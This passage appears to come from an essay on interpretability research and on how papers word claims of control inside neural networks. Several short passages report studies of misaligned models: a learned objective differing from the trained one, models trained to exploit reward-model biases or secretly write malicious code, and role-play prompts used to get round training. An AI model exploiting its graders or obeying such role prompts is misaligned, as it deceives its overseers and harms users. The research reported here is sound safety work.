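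For each puzzle, the researchers patched one square at a time with its activation from a slightly altered board. Patching the square where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, which matter for other reasons, the most influential other square averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37. A probe also identified the following move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

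One head in layer 12 often copies information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting a single number in its attention pattern to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. But this head is only one stage. Another 78 of the network's 360 heads, spread fairly evenly over all 15 layers, attend along the lines on which knights, bishops or rooks move. In puzzles with longer solutions, stopping the relevant ones from reading the later square lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases.

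Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that the network represents future moves up to the seventh and can consider more than one branch. But look-ahead does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles and concludes that look-ahead works normally on them but learned priors override it.

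The clearest example of a learned plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of it. The network's layers process the board several times before each move and receive their own earlier results. Probes applied to the activations at each square could predict whether the agent would later step there or push a box away, and in which direction.

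Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' vectors to the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. Across the three layers, interventions succeeded in 90 to 99 per cent of cases for the agent's own path and 56 to 81 per cent for the path of a box. With vectors from untrained probes, the rates were 28 to 34 per cent and 4 to 32 per cent respectively.

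*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how another network of the same design builds its plan. The network's main state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, and 59 of these hold planned moves. Small patterns of weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls contribute negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last steps. When two paths conflict, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

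Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't just due to their greater number. The plan therefore has its own channels, but the network builds it by repeating the same kind of local arithmetic at every square, without a separate planner.

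Ranking channels by intervention success rate would be misleading about which ones control the model. The most reliable intervention Taufeeque and colleagues tried, at 99.7 per cent, was on four channels that pass the next move to the output. Intervening on the channels for box movements, which hold much of the plan, succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time. The four output channels come last, so a change there is unlikely to be lost before it affects the move.

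The agent as a whole behaves somewhat like a controller, in that it corrects for disturbances. Bush and colleagues show examples in which a wall appears or disappears during a level and the agent changes its plan to suit the new board. In these examples, however, the whole network corrects itself as it acts on the board, and no part of the network regulates the others.

### Does an inner goal choose the plan?

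A Sokoban agent has only one task, whereas a network with many tasks might have a single goal behind all of them. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training would produce a network that is itself an optimiser. By their definition, an optimiser searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. In symbols, it picks

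$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in P} U(p)$$

where $P$ is the set of candidates and $U$ is the objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because the search for a good shape took place in the people who designed it. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that meets the definition a mesa-optimiser. They were concerned that its objective might differ from the one its developers trained it on.

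This hypothesis predicts that the network contains candidate plans, a process that scores them, and a representation of what the scores measure. Replacing that representation should redirect the same search towards a different objective. If the objective governs everything the model does, the change should affect its behavior in every task.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and a co-author set out in 2022, predicts something less tidy. It began as an account of how human values form and describes a learner as a collection of "shards", which are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts because similar contexts led to reward in the past. A simple way to write the idea is

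$$s(a) = \sum_i c_i(x)\,b_i(a)$$

where $s(a)$ is the total support for action $a$, $c_i(x)$ is how strongly the situation $x$ activates influence $i$, and $b_i(a)$ is that influence's support for the action. On this account, researchers should find several goal-related circuits, each active in some situations. Removing one should change behaviour in its own contexts and leave the rest alone.

These hypotheses often predict the same behaviour. Suppose a simulated mouse at a fork can go left to some cheese or right to a corner. One influence always gives the corner 2 points, and another gives the cheese 5 points minus its distance from the mouse. At a distance of 1, the mouse chooses the cheese by 4 points to 2, and at a distance of 4, it chooses the corner by 2 points to 1. An optimiser with a single objective that scored each destination by the same rules would make the same choices.

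*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that had learned to steer a mouse to cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The paper identifies eleven channels that track the cheese, and changing them partly redirected the mouse. The information about the cheese was redundant and spread out, and the network pursued different goals in different contexts. This fits shard theory better than a single stored objective, but the network was small and had learned only one kind of task.

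The Sokoban results partly support each side. The network has candidate paths, and the competition between them is a crude form of scoring, so it searches in roughly Hubinger and colleagues' sense. But nobody has isolated an objective that one could swap for another. The backward paths start at the target squares, so the goal is part of how the paths grow.

Hanna and Ameisen report "piecemeal planning abilities" without a unified mechanism in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Choosing "an" and finishing a couplet use different circuits, which counts against a single general planner in these models. Larger models could still develop one, because both kinds of planning improved with size.

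Researchers can also look for goals in models deliberately trained to misbehave. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes one model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that scored it during training, and another trained to write malicious code. The Jacobian lens, which reads out words a model is disposed to output, showed "reward" and "bias" in the first and "secretly" and "trick" in the second. These concepts were therefore active at the relevant moments, but to show that one of them works as an objective, researchers would have to find the alternatives it ranks.

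### How to find a persona in the activations

A persona is a character that a model keeps up over many replies, such as the helpful Assistant that companies train their chatbots to present. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, look for the direction that corresponds to a character trait. Given a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, a language model writes pairs of opposing instructions and a set of questions. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a third model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. The researchers average the residual stream over the answers that show it, do the same for those that don't, and subtract:

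$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

In two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, adding a multiple of such a vector made answers more evil, more sycophantic or more likely to contain invented facts, depending on the vector. Subtracting it reduced the trait, but strong steering also lowered scores on a general knowledge exam. The vectors can also be used to measure traits. How far the activations pointed along a vector just before a reply began correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the reply showed the trait. Much of this correlation came from differences between types of prompt, and it was weaker among prompts of one type. When further training changed a model's character, the shift along the vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with the change in behaviour.

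Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, apply a similar method to whole characters. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activations for each. The main way in which the roles differed was how much they resembled the default Assistant. The axis is the Assistant's average minus the average over the $n$ roles:

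$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar{h}_{\text{role } i}$$

Steering the models towards the Assistant made them more resistant to prompts to take on another identity. Steering them away made them adopt other identities more readily, and stronger steering in that direction often produced text in a mystical, theatrical style.

Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention, which they call activation capping. If $u$ is the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is a minimum level, the rule for an activation $h$ is

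$$h' = h - u\,\min(\langle h,u\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $\langle h,u\rangle$ measures how far the activation points along the axis. Suppose $\tau$ is 5. An activation at 3 gets an extra $2u$, which brings it up to 5, while one at 7 stays as it is. This cut harmful replies to prompts that use a role to get round a model's training by about half, with little or no loss on tests of ability.

The cap is a controller in the same sense as a thermostat, but the researchers added it because the models had no adequate equivalent of their own. In long conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the nature of AI, the activations drifted away from the Assistant end of the axis, while in coding conversations they stayed near it. The user's latest message predicted much of a reply's position on the axis. If the models had strongly regulated their persona, the activations would have returned to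 the Assistant end after drifting.

### A ruler, a summary or a setting?

Steering shows that persona directions affect a model's behaviour, since pushing along them changes what the model writes. A direction that only measured behaviour would not have this effect.

The direction could still be a summary of many separate dispositions. Suppose one number in the stream makes a model flatter people and another makes it agree with their mistakes. If both numbers average 1 higher in sycophantic answers than in other answers, subtracting the averages gives the vector (1, 1). Adding this vector increases flattery and agreement together, although no part of the model responds to sycophancy as a single quantity. Or the direction could be a single setting that many parts of the model respond to, as several devices in a heating system might respond to one summer/winter switch. Steering with the full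 vector would have the same result in both cases.

Adding the pieces of a direction separately would help to show whether it is a summary or a setting. Each piece of a summary should produce its own behaviour, while each piece of a setting should do little or produce a weaker version of the whole effect. Chen and colleagues took a step towards this test by comparing their vectors with features from a sparse autoencoder. They found several narrower features related to each trait, which makes "summary" the safer description of the trait vectors. The Assistant Axis is a summary by construction, since it averages over hundreds of roles. It may also contain a shared setting, but steering along the whole axis can't show that.

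The workspace experiments come closer to showing settings a model uses without outside steering. They compared a model after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, with the base model it came from. Post-training gave the J-space what the researchers call the Assistant's "point of view". Reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared while the model was still reading a user's message. Dehaene and colleagues note that the base model already had the workspace, so post-training changed its contents.

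Some of the new contents look like self-monitoring. The word "fictional" appeared when the model played a character other than Claude, "BUT" appeared when the researchers started the model's reply with words that went against its preferences, and "damn" appeared when it failed to keep a forbidden thought out of its activations. These readouts suggest that the model registers departures from the Assistant's usual behaviour, which a controller must do before it can correct them. They don't show that the signal helps to correct them.

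*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides stronger evidence of influence from a training experiment. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement, so the better behaviour depended largely on a handful of separate concepts, not one persona direction.

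### Masks and puppeteers

A popular drawing shows a language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, holding up a smiling mask. It implies that the Assistant is only a mask, and that something with a different character controls when the mask stays on. Lu and colleagues' results support the idea that the Assistant is one of many characters a model can produce. They give little support to the idea of a single character behind it, because moving models away from the Assistant led to a variety of human and nonhuman characters.

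In the puppeteer image, the underlying model operates every character and has purposes of its own. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) rejects this image and describes the underlying model as able to produce many characters, without any agenda that they serve. The argument is conceptual, so it can't rule out a hidden agenda in a particular model. To support the puppeteer image, researchers would have to find a goal that stays the same when the character changes and that affects which character appears.

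## How can the wording of papers be audited?

It is easy to see that "puppeteer" is a metaphor, but harder to find out how often a whole field uses such words, or whether two people reading the same paper would mark the same ones. Linguists have a procedure for marking metaphors consistently, which involves looking up every word. Computer scientists have mostly tried to measure how often papers describe systems as human-like, using software that can score hundreds of thousands of abstracts.

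### Checking every word

The standard procedure comes from ten metaphor researchers who called themselves the Pragglejaz Group, after the initials of their first names. They published it in *MIP* (2007). An analyst follows four steps:

1. Read the whole text to understand what it is about.
2. Divide it into lexical units, most of which are single words.
3. For each unit, work out its meaning in this context. Then check whether it has a more basic meaning in other contexts today, which may be more concrete, more closely tied to bodily action, more precise or historically older. If it does, decide whether the meaning in context contrasts with the basic one but makes sense by comparison with it.
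4. If so, mark the unit as metaphorical.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the tracing method behind the rhyme-planning results on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its description of its stand-in for a model's feed-forward blocks makes a good test for an audit: "each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer".

| Word | Meaning in this sentence | More basic meaning | Metaphorical? |
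|---|---|---|---|
| each, the, one | The usual meaning | None | No |
| feature | A unit in the stand-in, with an activation | A noticeable part of something, such as a face | Debatable |
| reads | Takes a vector as the input to a multiplication | Looks at writing and understands it | Yes |
| from | Shows which vector is the input | Shows where a movement starts | Yes |
| residual | Part of a technical name | Left over | Debatable |
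| stream | A running vector | A small river | Yes |
| at | Gives a stage in a calculation | Gives a place | Yes |
| layer | A stage in a calculation | A sheet of material on top of another | Yes |

Half of the ten words are metaphorical, and two more are debatable. The total also depends on the second step. An analyst who treats "residual stream" as a single technical term won't find it in an ordinary dictionary and has to decide whether it has a basic meaning.

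The procedure marks even metaphors so familiar that nobody notices them. This makes the results more consistent, but "stream" and "controller" get the same mark, although only "controller" suggests that something is in charge. An auditor interested in control would still have to check what each marked word implies.

### Guessing the pronoun

Checking words one at a time is too slow for a whole field. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) automates a narrower check: it measures how far a sentence treats a piece of technology as if it were a person. The method relies on English speakers mostly using "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things.

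One of their examples begins "the system must decide whether to admit it or reject it". The software replaces "the system" with a blank. RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in blanks, then gives a probability for every word that could go there. The researchers add up the probabilities of the human pronouns, do the same for the non-human ones, and take the natural logarithm of the ratio:

$$A(s) = \log \frac{P_{\text{human}}(s)}{P_{\text{non-human}}(s)}$$

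Suppose the human pronouns have a total probability of 0.12 and the non-human ones 0.04, with the rest going to other words. The ratio is 3 and the score is 1.10. A score of zero would mean both kinds were equally likely. In a second sentence the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.40, so the ratio is 0.05 and the score is −3.00. The score of a text is the average over its sentences, here −0.95. A text can therefore have a low score even if it contains a strikingly human-like sentence.

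Cheng and colleagues looked for sentences that mention an algorithm, system, model, approach, network, software, architecture or framework. They searched 601,964 abstracts in computer science and statistics, 55,185 abstracts in computational linguistics, and 13,719 news headlines about papers in the first group. Wording that describes these technologies as if they were human increased steadily in the abstracts from 2007 to 2023. Papers on language models had more of it than other papers, and the headlines had much more than the abstracts they were based on.

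To check the method, two of the researchers judged 400 sentences without seeing the scores. After two rounds they agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Sentences they judged human-like were more likely to have above-average scores. The average score in their random sample was −3.28, meaning non-human pronouns were about 27 times as likely as human ones, so most technical writing is not very human-like by this measure.

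The score depends on whether a person would fit into the sentence, so a sentence can score high even when it denies that models are like people. One example is "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes". A sentence about AI models that can mimic human cognition is among the low-scoring examples.

### How common is human-like wording?

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) counted the abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above zero, because an average score is hard to interpret. Across more than 200,000 computer science papers, the share of such abstracts rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024. Among papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40 per cent to 48 per cent.

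They also tested more than 50,000 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, where the share rose from 5 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2022. "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP" had one of the three highest rates of any topic in the archive, along with ethics and dialogue systems. Syntax, semantics and discourse had the lowest. Interpretability researchers often ask what a model "knows" or "understands", sometimes to show that it doesn't. Such denials can also get a high AnthroScore, so the high rate is weak evidence that these researchers believe their models are like people.

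When abstracts are counted this way, longer ones have more chances to qualify. If each sentence about a system had a 10 per cent chance of scoring above zero, independently of the others, 27 per cent of abstracts with three such sentences would count as human-like, and 41 per cent of those with five. Some of the rise could therefore come from abstracts mentioning their systems more often.

The levels are also hard to compare between collections. Computational linguistics was at 11 per cent at the end of 2022 and computer science as a whole was at 34 per cent at the start of 2023, even though Cheng and colleagues had found more human-like wording in computational linguistics than in other areas. Such a large gap probably comes more from how the researchers selected papers and sentences than from how people write, so the trend within each collection is more trustworthy than the difference between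 them.

In *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, Shardlow and Przybyła (2022) checked the first 100 abstracts from that year's ACL conference by hand. Of the 81 that concerned language models, 32 used human-like terms. That is 40 per cent of the papers on language models and at least 32 per cent of the whole sample, roughly three times the automated figure for the ACL Anthology in the same year. The Anthology also includes other conferences, and the two counts used different definitions. Shardlow and Przybyła counted phrases such as a model "addressing" a problem or "using" a technique, reasoning that the researcher does these things.

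They also proposed three levels of human-like wording. "The decoder generates the next token in a sequence" is not anthropomorphic. "The model produces a summary" is ambiguous, because it is correct but could mislead a non-expert. "The model writes a brand new article by itself" is explicitly anthropomorphic. They classed "the model predicted the class labels" as ambiguous and "correctly identified the labels" as explicit, though many readers would put both at the same level. Only one of the two authors applied the scheme, and they acknowledge that someone else might reach different conclusions. They wanted to start a discussion and did not intend the count as a precise measurement.

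*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more detailed list, with 19 types of expression. The list is based on 395 exchanges with systems such as Bing Chat and Replika, collected from 50 sources. It covers what the systems write to users, such as "Please don't hate me", which can suggest that a program has feelings that could be hurt. It wasn't designed for papers that describe systems. For descriptions of systems, DeVrio and colleagues point to earlier work by Inie and colleagues, who use four categories: thinking, agency, communication and biological metaphors. "Agency" comes closest to control, but something such as a thermostat can be in control without being an agent.

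### An audit by a language model

A language model can comment on far more text than a person can, and it can explain each objection. Discourse Depot, a website on AI literacy, uses one to produce the audits it publishes. *Metaphor, Explanation & Anthropomorphism Analysis* sets out the model's instructions, which are to find metaphors, map each one's source onto its target using Gentner's structure-mapping theory, suggest literal replacements, and sort explanations into seven types from the philosopher Robert Brown. Four types explain how something works, for example by where a behaviour came from or what function it serves, and the other three explain why an agent acts, by referring to its intentions, dispositions or reasons.

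Discourse Depot's audit of *Circuit Tracing* (2026) used a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each metaphor, the model recorded whether the paper acknowledged it as a metaphor and whether the wording hid the people responsible. A dashboard at the top gives three scores:

- 80 per cent of explanations treat the system as an agent.
- 88 per cent of metaphors appear as literal description.
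- 88 per cent of metaphors hide the human actors.

These percentages come from very few cases. The last two each mean seven out of eight metaphors. The dashboard describes the first as 8 out of 10 explanations, but the audit covers only five passages, with two labels each. The score therefore means that eight of the ten labels were agential. The model also chose which passages to examine. A paper with eight striking metaphors among a thousand plain sentences could get the same scores as one full of them.

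The website carries a warning that the findings are interpretations with no guarantee of accuracy. The record of the run supports that caution. The input was 5,041 tokens, or roughly 4,000 words, which is far less than the whole paper, yet the audit includes claims about how the language changes across the text. The publication date is listed as "2025-03-37", which is impossible. Only one run is on record, at a setting that adds slightly more randomness than the standard one, so it is unclear how many of the eight metaphors a second run would find.

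Some of the objections are reasonable. One is that calling a model "reluctant to reveal its goal" suggests an emotion that no experiment had measured. Following up this objection leads readers to the useful question of what the model actually did.

The audit is weaker on the statement that a model plans its rhymes. According to the audit, there is no planning, "only the deterministic resolution of conditional probabilities". But a network that calculates probabilities can also represent a rhyme in advance. The suggested replacement is that the system computes "intermediate token sequences" which make certain rhymes more likely. This is a different hypothesis about the mechanism, and it conflicts with Lindsey and colleagues' experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the rhyme features were active before the model had written any of the line.

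The audit's only comment on the companion paper, which reports that experiment, is an objection to the word "biology" in its title. The audit also doesn't discuss the checks in Ameisen and colleagues' own paper, in which they disturbed individual features and compared the effects with the ones their graphs predicted. The effects mostly matched. If "planning" has to mean conscious foresight, none of these experiments shows it, and an auditor could fairly ask for a narrower word. That objection to the word's implications would leave the finding in place.

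The treatment of "reads" has the opposite fault, because it turns a harmless word into a serious claim. According to the audit, saying that a feature "reads from" the residual stream suggests that artificial neurons have "their own micro-agency and comprehension". But Ameisen and colleagues give an equation for what happens:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big)$$

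Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ is a matrix of learned weights and $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ lists the activations of the features. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. "Reads from" means the stream is the input to this calculation, which anyone with the code can check. The Pragglejaz procedure also classifies "reads" as metaphorical, but that doesn't imply that readers will take the word to mean literacy.

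### Control claims that sound mechanical

AnthroScore, the hand count and the language-model audit all detect wording that makes a machine seem human, but many control claims don't use such wording. "The hub coordinates the other layers" and "This neuron gates refusal" both sound natural with "it" as the subject, so AnthroScore would probably give them low scores. Cheng and colleagues would not have scored either sentence, since their search terms include words for whole systems but not "neuron", "head", "layer" or "hub". Adding such words is easy, but the pronoun test would still miss control claims that sound mechanical.

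The verbs show the same gap. Ibrahim and Cheng list the 20 verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences and the 20 most typical of low-scoring ones. The first list includes "understand", "hallucinate" and "memorize". It also includes "guide", but neither list includes "control", "route", "gate" or "determine".

The audit of *Circuit Tracing* criticises "elects" in the clause "which determine whether it elects to answer a factual question" because the word implies free will. It does not criticise "determine", although that word expresses the control claim. The replacement text keeps "determine" and adds that a step in the process "routes processing toward a pre-programmed refusal response". This removes the implication of free will but adds a claim that one step directs the processing. Elsewhere the audit does criticise "determines", but there the word describes the whole model, and the objection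 is that it suggests conscious calculation.

### A coding scheme for control claims

An audit of control claims could begin by searching papers for nouns such as "controller", "executive", "hub", "gate", "switch" and "command", and verbs such as "controls", "determines", "governs", "routes", "drives" and "orchestrates". A person would then read each matching sentence in context and decide whether it makes a control claim.

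Some candidates would be excluded at this point. "We controlled for prompt length" describes the researchers' method, and "the router selects eight experts" literally describes a mixture-of-experts layer, where "router" has a fixed meaning. Denials such as "no single head controls the output" should get their own code so that they don't count as control claims. AnthroScore, by contrast, counts denials as human-like.

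For the remaining sentences, the coder would record what acts, what it acts on, which role the wording implies and how far the claim reaches. The roles could be the six from the heating system: contributing cause, bottleneck, gain-setter, switch, shared workspace and controller. Some wordings from earlier papers, together with two made-up examples, show how this might work:

| Wording | What acts | On what | Role implied | Reach |
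|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron "routes" English output to Chinese | Component | Output language | Switch | One behaviour |
| Command neurons "enforce the network's decision" | Components | Motor neurons | Bottleneck | One task |
| "This layer is the model's executive" (made up) | Component | Other components | Controller | Many tasks |
| "This neuron gates refusal" (made up) | Component | Refusal | Switch or gain-setter | One behaviour |

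The coder should also note whether the claim is in the title, the abstract or the body, since the crime experiments suggest that a metaphor influences how people interpret what they read after it more than what they read before it. The coder should record hedges such as "may control" too.

A word list will miss control claims that use other words, such as "everything downstream waits for this head". To estimate how many, coders could read a random sample of the sentences the search did not flag. If 200 of these contained four control claims, the rate would be 2 per cent, and a paper with 1,000 unflagged sentences would contain about 20 missed claims. The coders could then add the missing words to the list and repeat the check on new papers.

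At least two people should code the same sentences separately. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because most sentences contain no control claim and two careless coders would agree on many of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders read 100 sentences and each marks 20 as control claims. They both mark 14 of the same sentences and both leave 74 unmarked, so they agree on 88 per cent. By chance they would agree on $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.68$. Kappa is $(0.88 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.63, which is a good deal less impressive than 88 per cent.

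The coders should report their level of agreement on the first attempt. Cheng and colleagues reached 0.87 only after two rounds, and agreement in a later round is weaker evidence that a newcomer could apply the same instructions. A language model could act as another coder if it coded the same sentences as the people several times. This would show how well it agrees with itself and with them, neither of which is known for the Discourse Depot audit.

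Agreement about the role needs its own kappa, because two coders may agree that "gates" makes a control claim but disagree about whether it describes a switch or a gain-setter. More training would help if the instructions were unclear. But if trained coders still disagree after reading the whole paper, the paper probably doesn't specify the role, and "unclear" is the right code.

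## How can the claim behind a metaphor be tested?

Two coders may agree that "this neuron gates refusal" is a control claim without knowing whether it is true. To find out, someone has to work out what the word predicts and compare the predictions with experiments. One way to do this for a single sentence has six steps:

1. Quote the sentence, and note which component and which behaviour it describes.
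2. List what the metaphor implies. For control words, the six roles from the heating system are a useful starting point.
3. Cross out any implication that the authors disclaim.
4. Give each remaining implication a test, and a rival description that predicts a different result.
5. Compare the predictions with published interventions, and mark each implication as supported, contradicted or untested.
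6. Rewrite the sentence so that it claims only what the evidence supports.

A disclaimer removes an implication of a metaphor only if it is specific. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, compare the features in a model to the cells in a body, but warn against taking this too literally because the notion of a feature is still fuzzy. That removes the implication that features have clear boundaries. Readers can't tell which claim to drop from a general remark that the methods are imperfect.

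Rival descriptions matter because many experiments give the same result under a strong claim and a weak one. Suppose the strong claim is that a neuron "gates" refusal, meaning the model can refuse only when the neuron is active. The weaker claim is that the neuron is one of many that add to the score for a refusal. Ablating it would reduce refusals in both cases. Only the strong claim implies that the model never refuses with the neuron off, even when a request strongly activates every other refusal neuron.

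These steps combine published tests, but there is no standard protocol for auditing metaphors. Even for interpretability methods in general, Barez and colleagues still call for standard ways to evaluate results, and describe some earlier proposals as largely conceptual. In the protocol they recommend, researchers define the behaviour, choose baselines, and apply the method several times with different settings. They then score the results on five dimensions: whether importance scores match causal effects; how much of the behaviour the explanation covers; how stable the explanation is; whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific; and whether people can use the explanation. They report all five scores, along with the failures. Even when this protocol shows that a finding is solid, a writer can still describe it with too strong a word.

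### Making the same change in the network and the description

Causal abstraction is a formal way to check whether a description fits both the inside of a network and its outputs. A researcher writes the description as a small algorithm, changes a value inside it, and makes the corresponding change in the network. If the description is right, the algorithm and the network should then give the same answer.

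Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with four items. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does:

$$y = \big[(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big]$$

One possible algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and answers "yes" if the two results are the same. For the input A A B C, only the left pair matches, so the answer is "no". For D E F F, the left pair doesn't match. If we copy that left result into the first run, both results are "no match" and the algorithm's answer changes to "yes". If part of the network holds the left result, copying its activation from the second input into the first run should also change the network's answer to "yes".

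Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm agree}}{\text{all swaps}}$$

This is patching with a prediction attached, because the algorithm specifies what the new output should be.

Researchers also need to know which part of the activation holds the left result. The result may be spread over many neurons, so they train an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activation into a new list of numbers. They then swap some of these numbers and convert the list back. A linear map amounts to choosing directions in the activation space, but a non-linear map can be much more complicated.

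Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task if the map can be any reversible function. Passing the test is then uninformative. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can lead to any of the possible outputs. A swap usually creates a combination of numbers that no real input produces. An unrestricted map can convert each of these combinations into whichever activation produces the answer the algorithm predicts, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

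The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, and researchers might be unable to find it from a limited number of examples. But experiments in the same paper show that the problem can arise in practice. On the matching task, non-linear maps were over 80 per cent accurate in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on the kind of name-completion task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had traced in GPT-2 small. Non-linear maps matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to untrained models of every size the researchers tried.

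Linear maps were less likely to produce a false match. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task. But a linear map can miss information that a network doesn't store along directions, so Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. An auditor can at least check that the researchers named the type of map in advance and tried the same type on an untrained network.

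### What to compare a result with

Testing a method on an untrained network shows whether it would find the proposed mechanism anywhere. Researchers need a different baseline to check whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. For the language neuron, Liu did this by applying doses to ten random neurons. For ablation, Barez and colleagues recommend removing random components of the same size and comparing the damage.

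They also propose a score for specificity, which compares an intervention's effect on the target behaviour with its effects on other behaviours:

$$\text{Specificity} = \frac{|s_{\text{target}}|}{\sum_{B} |s_B|}$$

Here $s_B$ is the average change in behaviour $B$, and the sum includes the target. Suppose ablating a neuron lowers a refusal score by 0.30 and the scores for arithmetic and translation by 0.05 each. The specificity is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If the researchers add ten more tasks, each of which also falls by 0.05, the specificity drops to 0.30/0.90 = 0.33, although the neuron is the same. Specificity can therefore be compared only between components tested on the same tasks.

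A high specificity score supports only some metaphors. "This neuron gates refusal" predicts high specificity, while "this neuron is the model's executive" predicts low specificity, because an executive should affect many tasks. But low specificity alone can't establish that a neuron is an executive, because specificity would also be low if the neuron were something every task needs, such as a super weight.

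### When many circuits fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests identify a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "the first without the second" or "the second without the first". These methods give the same outputs but calculate different intermediate values. For example, when both inputs are 1, the "at least one" check is true, while both "without" checks are false.

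Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. When they tested two candidate algorithms using interchange interventions, both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to locate them in the network.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction stopped at about four gates. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these toy networks are very different from language models and that the problem may not carry over, but they argue that anyone who thinks it doesn't should show why it would disappear.

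Philosophers have questioned whether researchers should expect a single answer. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only real one. They think researchers should likewise judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. This is a good reason to accept a description in terms of neurons alongside one in terms of layers. It doesn't resolve the conflict in the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. Two explanations can't both be right if a neuron computes "at least one" according to the first and "the first without the second" according to the other.

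Several explanations may be good enough for someone who only wants to predict or change the output, but claiming that a particular part is in charge requires evidence against the alternatives. A researcher who has found one sufficient circuit and hasn't looked for others can accurately call it "a circuit that can produce the behaviour", but not "the circuit that controls the behaviour".

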